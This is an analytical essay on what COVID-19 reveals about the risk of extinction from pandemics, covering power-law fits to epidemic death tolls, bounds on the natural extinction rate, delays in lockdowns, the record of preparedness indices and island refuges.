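A power law with an exponent below 1 has an infinite average, but an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by converting death tolls to a scale without an upper limit, fitting the power law on that scale and converting back. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, shows that the conversion assigns extra probability to pandemics that kill nearly everyone, for no physical reason. Corral tried other ways of ending the curve, each as arbitrary as the original. The average toll of an epidemic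 with more than 200,000 deaths ranged from 2.7 million to 30 million depending on which ending was used, and there was no way to choose between them from the data.

Extrapolations to near-extinction deserve little confidence. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimate that if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive, a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur on average at least once every 12,000 years. The most intense epidemic in their data killed 0.57% of humanity per year, so they are extrapolating to events roughly 90 times as intense.

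The tournament's forecasters did not extrapolate in this way. The superforecasters' medians fall by a factor of 3.6 between a 1% event and a 10% event, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.56, close to the published fits. They fall by a factor of more than 500 between a 10% event and extinction, another tenfold increase, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.7. The forecasters evidently thought that killing the last survivors is much harder than killing the first tenth of the population. This is reasonable because a pathogen runs out of hosts and some groups live in isolation, but no data on past pandemics can confirm the size of the drop.

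### Survivorship and the bound on natural extinction

Humanity's survival of every pandemic so far is weaker evidence of low extinction risk than it seems, because no one can record the extinction of their own species. Anyone who looks back will find an unbroken run of survival, whether the risk was low or their ancestors were lucky. This survivorship bias is strongest for extinction and much weaker for smaller disasters such as the Black Death, which left many survivors to write about it.

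The length of time humans have survived can still be evidence about the extinction rate. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from fossils showing that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate from natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they treat that rate as almost certainly too high. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10%, so the true rate is probably lower still. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this 10% bound to 1 in 870,000.

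These bounds cover all natural causes together, including unknown ones. Over the 78 years to 2100, an annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to 0.09%, and 1 in 870,000 adds up to 0.009%. The biorisk experts' median for natural pathogens alone, 0.01%, is about equal to the tighter bound for all natural causes, while the superforecasters' 0.0018% is about a fifth of it. COVID-19 added only four years to a 200,000-year record of survival, so the case for a low natural extinction risk was as strong in 2019 as it is today.

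To test for survivorship bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the time early humans needed to become observers, able to date fossils and ask about extinction rates. Their simplest model gives this step the same chance of happening each year. However small that chance is, the strictest bound loosens by a factor of only about 1.2, and the 1 in 87,000 bound by a factor of less than 2. This is because, if extinction rates were high, the few lineages lucky enough to produce observers would mostly have done so early. If a species typically lasted 1,000 years and observers typically took a million years to appear, the rare observers would usually look back on about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans look back on 200,000.

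Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried models in which the chance of observers arising increases over time, observers arise through a sequence of several steps, or they arise after a fixed waiting time. The argument fails if observers always need about 200,000 years to develop, because then every observer sees a long history whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such rigid timing implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing of development varied by more than 100,000 years even within one species.

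The other check on the bound uses events that humans could have recorded whether they were common or rare. Typical extinction rates for mammals, the lifespans of other human species and the frequency of mass extinctions are all consistent with the bound. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide strike about once in 6 million years. Supereruptions may occur about once in 17,000 years, which is more often than the bound allows for extinction. But people lived through one 74,000 years ago, so an eruption of that size does not necessarily cause human extinction.

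The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Natural pandemics are a borderline case, because air travel can carry a disease to places it would not have reached in the past. Natural disease would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year only if modern conditions had raised the risk at least 14-fold, using the most cautious bound, or at least 870-fold, using the tightest. Either would be a large increase, but it is possible.

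Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence did not exist for nearly all of humanity's 200,000 years, so surviving that long is no evidence about the risk they pose. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare this kind of risk with natural risk using the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the annual extinction risk from all natural causes.

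## Judging how people and governments reacted

The optimistic claim that humanity "responded" could mean that governments had prepared, or that people and governments acted once they could see the danger. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, which made the best case for optimism in June 2020, concedes that preparation was poor and relies only on the second meaning. It calls this late but forceful reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, mock Latin from a Terry Pratchett novel for "we who are about to die don't want to". On this view, people have a strong and predictable short-term aversion to danger. This aversion can't replace planning and fades once the threat no longer seems imminent, but it prevents the very worst outcomes.

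### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

The post's main evidence is a list of forecasts that proved too pessimistic. On 1 March 2020 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on LessWrong, predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned against expecting much from governments that copied only a few superficial features of China's policy. Two months later, countries including New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their outbreaks with only some of China's measures. British government modellers expected London to run out of intensive-care beds, but it did not. Tara Kirk Sell, a health-security researcher, admitted that she had had little faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

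British officials also doubted that the public would obey a lockdown for long enough. The best-known version of this doubt was "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions, so ministers should not impose them too early. The post blames the government's behavioural scientists for the doubt, but they seem not to have believed in behavioural fatigue. A behavioural scientist's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives fear of fatigue as a reason for the initial delay. Yet Wood (2020), in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'*, reported that the government's behavioural advisers did not agree that it exists. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, says that hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for it. Pagel thinks the idea mainly delayed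 serious discussion of a lockdown, since the government's scientific advisory group did not recommend one until shortly before it began. Most people complied with the lockdown when it came.

Four years before the pandemic, Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, described sleepwalk bias, the tendency to assume that people will sleepwalk into disaster more often than they really do. Schubert suggests that this happens because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and because people confuse predictions, which state what will happen, with warnings, which state what will happen unless someone acts.

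Readers of Schubert's post objected that disasters also happen despite warnings, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. To measure the bias, someone would have to count how many warnings in a representative sample came true, and neither side had that data. The list of failed COVID-19 forecasts has the same weakness, because its author looked for forecasts that had been too pessimistic. Some optimistic forecasts did no better. The post approvingly cites forecasters who expected fewer than 10 million deaths. They were right about reported deaths, which reached 7.0 million, but excess deaths were more than twice their limit.

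### Why the forecasts failed

Dai's forecast of disaster failed mostly because it overestimated the danger, rather than because people reacted. Its 190 to 760 million deaths among 3.9 billion infected people imply a fatality rate of 5% to 20%. Rates that high came from early data suggesting that 10% to 20% of infected people of every age would need a hospital bed, and from the fear that most of them would die without one. The true hospitalisation rate was much lower. The post's author later put it at 2.3% for Britain, by dividing the 131,412 patients admitted by late July 2020 by an estimated 5.75 million infections.

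At the 2% fatality rate the post gives for overwhelmed hospitals, Dai's 3.9 billion infections would cause 78 million deaths. Correcting the fatality rate therefore cuts the upper forecast by about nine tenths, before accounting for any response to the pandemic. The remaining 78 million deaths are still 3.5 times the actual 22.1 million, and lockdowns, voluntary caution, vaccines and the youth of the world's population must together account for that difference.

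The post's author knew about the hospitalisation figures and replied, fairly, that these figures could not explain wrong forecasts about how many people would be infected or what governments would do. The doubts about compliance and about suppression outside China support the argument better than the forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths, although that forecast is more striking and easier to quote.

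Other forecasts proved wrong because people acted on them. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that half a million people in Britain would die if the virus spread unchecked, and about 250,000 under the milder policy the government then favoured. As The Conversation recounts, the government dropped that policy within days. When Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, later lowered the expected toll, sceptics took this as an admission of error. Ferguson answered that the new figure reflected the new restrictions and that the estimate for an unchecked epidemic had not changed.

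Some forecasts of this kind cannot be accurate, because governments act on them. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if governments act, and that governments act only when forecasters put the risk above 25%. Any forecast above 25% then makes the true risk 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%, so no single number can be right. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions instead, which here would be "40% without action, 10% with it". The Imperial College estimates had this form, so the actual death toll can't refute the figure for an unchecked epidemic.

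This limits what an optimist can infer from warnings that did not come true. If a warning helped cause the response, people who conclude from COVID-19 that such warnings are usually exaggerated will be slower to act on the next one.

### How caution holds R near 1

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one case infects, and R0 is its value before anyone reacts or is immune. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. The original strain of SARS-CoV-2 had an R0 of around 3. In the United States, R stayed close to 1 for months in 2020, even though the country had no consistent national policy and few people were immune.

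The post explains this with a feedback loop, an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander. When cases rise, people hear about full hospitals and stay at home, and governments impose restrictions. Each case then infects fewer people, so R drops below 1 and cases fall. People feel safer and go out again, governments lift restrictions, R climbs back above 1, and the cycle repeats.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, turned this loop into a model. They divide the transmission rate by 1 + (δ/δc)^k, where δ is the number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which people halve their risky contacts, and k is how sharply they react around that point. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, growth stops when this divisor equals R0. Deaths then settle at about

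δ = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

In a region of 10 million people who halve their contacts when deaths reach 50 a day, with R0 = 3 and k = 1, deaths would level off at 50 × 2, or 100 a day. If 1% of infected people die, that means 10,000 infections a day. The region would need almost two years to infect the two thirds of its people required for herd immunity, with 36,500 deaths a year. An R of 1 is compatible with ten deaths a day or a thousand, depending on how many deaths people will tolerate before they change their behaviour, so it doesn't show that the response is going well.

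The loop is also imperfect. When Weitz and colleagues added a delay of one to four weeks between infection and death to their model, cases swung up and down, and longer delays made the swings larger. They then compared deaths with phone-based mobility data in 17 American states. In nearly all of them, people started moving around more before deaths peaked, whereas the simple model predicts that this happens afterwards. The model fitted the data better when people in it tired of staying at home but kept up other precautions, such as wearing masks.

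Other models show how fatigue could weaken distancing. In *A Dynamical Framework for Modeling Fear of Infection* (2020), frustration with distancing can outweigh fear and lead to an uncontrolled outbreak. In *Time-varying Cost of Distancing* (2022), a long, strict lockdown wears people out so much that almost all the benefit of their voluntary caution disappears. These results come from equations, so they show only that the fatigue British officials worried about was possible. The officials' mistake was to treat it as a reason to start late, when an early start might have allowed a shorter lockdown.

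*Four Stylized Facts about COVID-19* (Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha, 2020) found that R hovered around 1 "virtually everywhere in the world" after the first 30 days of an epidemic. The version that Atkeson and colleagues published in 2024 is more cautious, reporting that the growth rate of deaths fluctuated substantially around zero and continued to differ a lot between places.

Any disease that persists for years must have an average R close to 1, whatever the reason. If each round of infection takes five days, a year contains 73 rounds. Over that time, an R of 1.2 would multiply cases about 600,000-fold, and an R of 0.8 would eliminate the virus almost anywhere. The early months of COVID-19 are informative because R fell to 1 before immunity could explain it. In Britain, surveys in July 2020 found antibodies in only 6% to 7% of people.

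### How large a cut in transmission is needed

To stop an epidemic from growing, people have to cut transmission by at least 1 − 1/R0, so that each case infects no more than one other person. According to the post, European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, a cut of 73% to 80% from an R0 of 3. The table applies the same proportional cut to other viruses.

| R0 | Cut needed to stop growth | R after a cut of 73% to 80% |
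|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| 8 | 87.5% | 1.6 to 2.1 |

The lockdowns that suppressed COVID-19 in the spring of 2020 would have failed against a virus with an R0 of 8. Even with everyone obeying the rules, R would have been 1.6 to 2.1, and at five days per round of infection, cases would have multiplied between 17 and 86 times in a month. According to one post, the late response would have worked perfectly with an R0 of 1.5 to 2 but would clearly have been inadequate with an R0 of 8. The success of the response therefore depended partly on how contagious the virus was, which nobody chose.

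If the virus kept spreading after an 80% cut in transmission, people might withdraw further. In the model by Weitz and colleagues, they keep withdrawing until growth stops, but a more contagious virus causes more deaths. In the example above, raising R0 from 3 to 8 raises the plateau from 100 deaths a day to 350. The model sets no limit on how far people can withdraw. In reality, someone has to grow food, run power stations and nurse the sick, and people who share a home infect each other. Stopping growth at an R0 of 8 takes a cut of 87.5%, which leaves 12.5% of normal transmission. The European lockdowns left 20% to 27%, and nobody knows whether a large country could keep up the deeper cut for months.

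The pandemic came closest to this situation with the Omicron variant, which spread much more easily than the original strain. More than 30,000 people died with COVID-19 in Britain between November 2021 and June 2022, although most adults had been vaccinated and the variant was less severe. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines less effective.

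### Voluntary caution and legal orders

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson used data on visits to American businesses to separate the effect of legal orders from that of people's own choices. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and the orders explained only 7 of those points. Visits started to fall before the orders took effect, fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and shifted from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered only modestly. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Research update drivers of economic decline* describes a follow-up on later months, which again found that the orders had modest effects and that local deaths had a strong effect.

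This supports the idea that people react strongly without being forced to, but it doesn't show that the orders were useless. School closures or bans on large events may have reduced transmission without much changing the number of visits to shops. An order can also frighten people in neighbouring places, so comparing those places would miss part of its effect.

The importance of voluntary caution also points to a weakness in the optimistic argument, because staying at home protected the person who did it as well as everyone else. One commenter on the post feared that voluntary caution had worked only because it was "a very selfishly effective intervention". The commenter thought this would explain why most governments did so little in January and February, when the danger to any one person still seemed small.

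*Nash epidemics* (2024) supports this with game theory. In its model, each person weighs the burden of distancing against the risk of infection, given what everyone else is doing. The amount of distancing is proportional to the current number of cases and to the harm of being infected. Below a certain level of harm, which depends only on R0, people hardly distance at all. The model gives some grounds for hope about deadlier diseases, because people would distance more if infection were more harmful, but not about dangers where the person who has to act is not the one who would suffer.

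Self-interest only partly explains how people reacted. An unvaccinated 25-year-old in a rich country had roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying if infected, yet many people that age stayed at home for months. Some were protecting parents and grandparents, some were obeying the law, and some probably overestimated their own risk. Nobody has measured these motives well enough to say how people would behave if they had no selfish reason to stay at home.

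### What a week's delay cost

England provides the most closely argued case of a late response. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance from 16 March 2020 and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The official inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions on 20 November 2025. Hallett's *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* calls February 2020 "a lost month" and sums up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. It adds that if the advisory measures had started sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

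The figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimated 48,600 deaths in the actual first wave, 25,600 if lockdown had come a week earlier (range 15,900 to 38,400), and 132,800 if it had come a week later. The range implies that locking down a week earlier would have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. A week made such a difference because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every five days, a seven-day delay multiplies them by 2.6, and later deaths rise in proportion.

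The inquiry overstated how certain this was. Writing for the UK's statistics regulator, Humpherson (2026) objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* to the statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. Ferguson had also confirmed to the regulator that the modelled scenario moved the advisory measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted the criticism of the wording but maintained that the evidence as a whole supported locking down a week earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also modelled moving both sets of measures a week earlier, and estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and a full lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. The two models' estimates differ by many thousands of deaths, but both found that the delay greatly increased the death toll.

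Neither estimate covers the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warn that unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the inquiry did not suggest the UK's total of 227,000 deaths would have been lower.

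Some critics reject the estimate altogether. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and calls it "simply not credible" that one extra week could have almost halved deaths. It also cites a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that adopted such policies earlier.

Much of this conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Lockdown studies estimate what legal orders added to what people were already doing. Goolsbee and Syverson found that people were already doing a great deal, so the addition could be small. The English models estimate what would have happened if the entire change in behaviour, voluntary and compulsory, had come a week sooner. Legal orders could therefore have had a small effect even if earlier action would have had a large one. It would be a mistake to use the 23,000 figure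 as the effect of a legal order, or the 3% figure as the effect of the whole reaction. The finding about early and late countries is harder to reconcile with the models. But governments did not choose their dates at random, and those facing fast-growing outbreaks had more reason to act early, which would make early action look less effective than it was.

Inexperience does not fully explain the delay. In the autumn of 2020 ministers had better data, more tests and months of warning about a second wave. England still had no short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September or early October, and went into a longer one on 5 November. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, but it did not impose its own short lockdown until 23 October. When the more transmissible Alpha variant spread in December, all four UK governments kept their plans to relax the rules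 for Christmas until infections reached critical levels. Hallett called the repetition of these failings "inexcusable". Knowing about the danger evidently did not make governments act much sooner, and they waited until they could see the harm.

This habit would lead to far more deaths with a deadlier disease. Suppose a virus had spread exactly like COVID-19 in England but killed ten times as many of the people it infected. If everyone had reacted on the same dates, the extra week of delay would have led to about 230,000 deaths instead of 23,000. People would probably have reacted sooner to so many deaths, but the first deaths would still have come weeks after the infections that caused them.

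### Conditions for a reactive response

According to Schubert, people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster when it arrives too fast, they cannot see it clearly, it seems less pressing than other concerns, they would rather leave the effort to others, or the problem is technically too hard. These circumstances and the evidence from COVID-19 suggest four conditions for a reactive response to work.

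- The harm has to be visible early. Britain had so few tests that officials realised only around 13 March 2020 that true cases were several times higher than they had thought. Reports from hospitals in northern Italy, where the epidemic was about ten days ahead, did much to change opinion elsewhere in Europe.

- The signal has to come soon after the cause. Suppose infections double every three days and 1% of infected people die. If death comes three weeks after infection, about 12,800 people have been infected by the time of the first death. If it comes 60 days after infection, the number is over 100 million.

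- There has to be time to act between the first visible harm and the point where action is useless. COVID-19 unfolded over months, so governments could react late, see the result and try again. Even their worst delays did not end the chance to do better.

- Individuals need something useful to do, preferably something that also protects them. Anyone could avoid crowds without waiting for an agreement or an invention. With climate change, by contrast, one person's sacrifice does almost nothing for that person.

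Even if all four conditions hold, the available action has to be strong enough, as the arithmetic for an R0 of 8 shows. People who expect humanity to rescue itself at the last moment from some other threat should therefore be able to say what people would see, how soon, and what they could then do about it. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* tentatively suggests that nuclear war or artificial intelligence might provoke a weaker reaction than a disease, because people have no comparable instincts or memories to draw on.

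## Judging whether preparation made countries safer

Most governments reacted late to COVID-19, but a few kept the virus out almost completely for more than a year. This variation matters more for extinction risk than the average response does, because humanity survives if even one large population protects itself. The average still matters for the death toll, since every country's deaths add to the total.

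Suppose 20 populations try to isolate themselves from a pathogen that kills everyone it reaches, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as an early warning, they succeed or fail together and the probability is only 10%. The pandemic's lessons about extinction therefore depend on how much outcomes varied between countries, and on whether what protected the best performers would also work against a worse pathogen.

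*Lessons learned and lessons missed* compares industrialised countries over 52 weeks before mass vaccination. Deaths were 3% to 6% below the expected level in Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, and at least 20% above it in the United States, Poland, Czechia and Slovakia.

### The record of the preparedness scores

Two sets of scores were available before the pandemic. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, first published in October 2019, rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their political and social "risk environment". The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary assessment that WHO launched after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016.

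In the first tests of the two preparedness scores, countries rated as better prepared tended to have more reported deaths per million people. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compares the scores with deaths reported up to 1 July 2020. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.37, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Part of the reason was timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain for longer. The correlation between index score and death rate fell from 0.52 early on to about zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. Better-prepared countries also count their dead more completely and tend to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for these differences in turn, 300 days after each country's first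 case. A 10% higher score was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths, but with a 7% lower death rate after correcting for under-counting and a 10% lower rate after also correcting for age. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) also applied both corrections, using data from 183 countries. It divided IHME's estimate of each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 by the deaths the country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before this age adjustment and −0.39 after it, which means that the score accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries in the adjusted figures.

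This result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates of excess deaths with those from WHO or The Economist. IHME had no death records for more than 100 of the 183 countries, so it used a model to estimate their excess deaths. If the model's inputs reflect the quality of government or health care, some of the correlation could come from the model. The GHS Index website discloses that the research team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index.

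The index's risk environment category had a correlation of −0.59 with deaths, and it was the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. Government effectiveness, which is part of that category, had a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.12 for having practised a response plan and −0.03 for emergency operations. Well-governed countries did better, but there is much less evidence that preparing specifically for a pandemic helped.

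The United States had the highest preparedness score in the world, but its age-adjusted death toll was only the 41st lowest among 57 rich countries. This is weak evidence that preparation is useless, though critics often cite it as proof, because it is only one country and the index measures what a government could do, whether or not its leaders do it. Quoting the −0.39 without mentioning that it depends on one set of death estimates overstates the case for preparation. A claim about preparedness and COVID-19 means little without the date, the source of the death figures and whether they are adjusted for age.

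### Trust in government and in other people

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), a *Lancet* study of 177 countries up to September 2021, measured separately how many people caught the virus and what share of them died. A death rate combines the two, and some countries did well on only one. Taiwan and Vietnam had few infections but a high fatality rate, while Qatar and Georgia had the reverse. The number of infections is more useful for judging extinction risk, because a low fatality rate may reflect good hospitals, which would help less against a disease that doctors cannot treat.

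One group of researchers first adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, national income and likely past exposure to similar viruses, and adjusted fatality rates for age, obesity and other health risks. They then tested 28 measures that governments can influence. Neither preparedness score had a meaningful relation to infections or fatality rates. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the same institute but reached a different conclusion, so the answer depends on modelling choices, and any true relation is probably weak.

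Trust had a stronger relation to infections, though not to fatality rates. Trust in other people was measured as the share of survey respondents who said that "most people can be trusted". If the relation is causal, raising that share to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by 40% (range 24% to 51%), and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13% (range 6% to 18%).

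It is hard to establish that the relation is causal. Bollyky and colleagues tested each kind of trust separately, and trust in other people is lower where inequality and corruption are higher, so those factors may account for some of the 40%. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after their government had handled the pandemic well or badly. The background factors left more than 60% of the variation in infections unexplained. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* also links higher trust to lower mortality. Because it covers a single country, differences in national record-keeping are a less likely explanation, but it does not show that trust was the cause.

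### New Zealand and other elimination cases

New Zealand's success owed little to its written plan. According to *The End of the Elimination Strategy*, the country's 2017 pandemic plan assumed mitigation, which means slowing a disease without trying to stop it. But the virus arrived late because the country is remote, which gave the government time to watch what was happening elsewhere. It chose elimination instead, aiming to cut infections to zero and end every new outbreak.

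Doctors identified New Zealand's first case on 28 February 2020. In March the government closed the border to most non-citizens and ordered a national lockdown. People who were allowed in spent 14 days in guarded quarantine facilities. The virus escaped from these facilities several times, and the government responded with further lockdowns. The government gave up trying to eliminate the virus during the Delta wave in late 2021, when most people had been vaccinated, but kept the border closed until February 2022. Most New Zealanders were therefore vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus.

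Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, estimate 2,849 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or 2.0% more deaths than expected (range 0.5% to 3.3%). Excess mortality in many comparable countries was close to 10%. The New Zealand estimate was 1,040 until a new census showed that the country had fewer old people than statisticians had thought, which lowered expected deaths. The choice of baseline years has an even larger effect, moving the estimate anywhere from −316 to 4,073. MRINZ's *Long-term mortality study highlights effectiveness of New Zealand COVID-19 public health measures* reports no substantial rebound in deaths from other causes after the country reopened.

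Ireland, like New Zealand, is a rich island country, and it has a similar population, but it never pursued elimination. Summers, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes*, compared six rich island countries and found 20 excess deaths per 100,000 people in New Zealand and 229 in Ireland by the end of 2023. New Zealand's typical restrictions were also the least strict of the six, because life inside the border was mostly normal between outbreaks.

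The elevenfold gap is an overestimate. New Zealand's revised figure is about 55 per 100,000, which makes the gap roughly fourfold. Ireland's figure is also uncertain. Griffin's *How the OECD calculated excess covid deaths in Ireland* describes an OECD analysis that puts Ireland among the four countries with the lowest excess deaths, alongside New Zealand. The difference before vaccination is clearer. In one week of January 2021, about 440 people in Ireland died with COVID-19, while New Zealand had almost no infections. This difference was not entirely a matter of choice, since Ireland has an open land border with the United Kingdom.

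Taiwan relied much more on preparation. It had built up its public health system before the pandemic, began restricting arrivals in January 2020, and quarantined many travellers at home while tracking them electronically. It needed no lockdown in 2020. The GHS Index does not score Taiwan, so the index's track record omits one of the best examples of preparation that worked.

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 countries. After adjustment for age, the five that explicitly pursued elimination (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged 2.1 fewer deaths than expected per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, while the others averaged 166.5 more than expected. Seven countries had fewer deaths than expected over those two years, and their index scores and methods differed widely.

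| Country | GHS Index score, 2021 | Days with the strictest border closure | Cumulative deaths stayed below expected until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua and Barbuda | 30.0 | 0 | at least the end of 2023 |
| Barbados | 34.9 | 0 | March 2022 |
| Mongolia | 41.0 | 406 | November 2021 |
| Iceland | 48.5 | 0 | November 2020 |
| Japan | 60.5 | 512 | March 2022 |
| New Zealand | 62.5 | 709 | April 2023 |
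| Taiwan | not scored | 200 | June 2022 |

The dates come from a separate dataset, and the revised estimate for New Zealand would make its date earlier. In this table, only New Zealand and Taiwan had an explicit elimination strategy, so a country could keep deaths low without one. Mongolia kept deaths low for a time despite its long land borders.

Among islands, longer closures went with fewer deaths, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The link was no longer statistically significant when Boyd and colleagues adjusted for corruption in the 19 islands with data. The dataset lists exactly zero excess deaths for six Pacific states with long closures, which is probably an assumption rather than a measurement. The figures also stop before most of these countries reopened. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes how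 Hong Kong used elimination to keep deaths very low in 2020 and 2021, then had a large Omicron epidemic in 2022. Many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated. Because elimination postpones infection, its benefit depends on what people do with the extra time.

Even so, the scale of the delay matters for extinction risk. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that China had had about 1 infection per 1,000 people by September 2021, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. The Chinese figure relies on official data and may be too low. But even if it were ten times as high, only about 1% of people in China, home to more than a sixth of humanity, would have been infected 21 months into the pandemic.

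### Islands as refuges

Before the pandemic, two New Zealand researchers, Boyd and Wilson (2020), ranked island nations with more than 250,000 people by how well they might preserve humanity. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* scored each nation on its population, location, resources and society. Large populations scored better because they could more easily rebuild a technological civilization. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

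All three countries had low death tolls in 2020 and 2021, which modestly supports the ranking. But much of the ranking depends on whether an island could feed and power itself, and COVID-19 did not test that. New Zealand stopped most travellers, but ships and freight aircraft kept bringing fuel, medicines, machine parts and the vaccines that allowed the country to reopen. Earlier research on border closure had assumed that trade would continue, and one of the researchers told North & South, a New Zealand magazine, that their plan was for police and the military to manage ships' crews at the border.

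Without trade, New Zealand would quickly run short of supplies. It imports all its refined fuel, and *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024) estimates that its stored diesel would last weeks with ordinary use and months with strict rationing, whereas the border closure lasted 709 days. New Zealand also cannot make many of the spare parts for its farm and food-processing machinery, according to the University of Otago. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) counts New Zealand among the islands most likely to keep feeding themselves, but warns that failures in energy and manufacturing could still cause rapid social breakdown. A pandemic that killed enough workers abroad could also stop trade, even if no infected person reached New Zealand.

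Isolation can work even against a disease with a high death rate. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, strict maritime quarantine delayed or prevented the virus's arrival in at least four South Pacific jurisdictions, including American Samoa, according to *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005) puts the deaths in neighbouring Western Samoa, which let an infected ship land, at 19% to 22% of the population.

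Isolation is much more sensitive to how much notice a country gets. Suppose that the share of travellers who are infected doubles every five days, and that an island admitting 5,000 travellers a day closes its border when that share reaches 1 in 100,000. It will have admitted about 0.4 infected people on average, with a 68% chance of having admitted none. If the disease spreads unnoticed for another 30 days before the border closes, the average rises 64-fold to about 25, and the chance of having admitted none is practically zero.

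An island that closes its borders too late can still eliminate the disease, as New Zealand did in 2020. But its lockdown must be strict enough to stop the virus spreading, and Europe's lockdowns in spring 2020 would have failed against a much more contagious virus. If a pathogen spread everywhere before anyone noticed it, every refuge would face this problem at once, and their chances of survival would no longer be independent.

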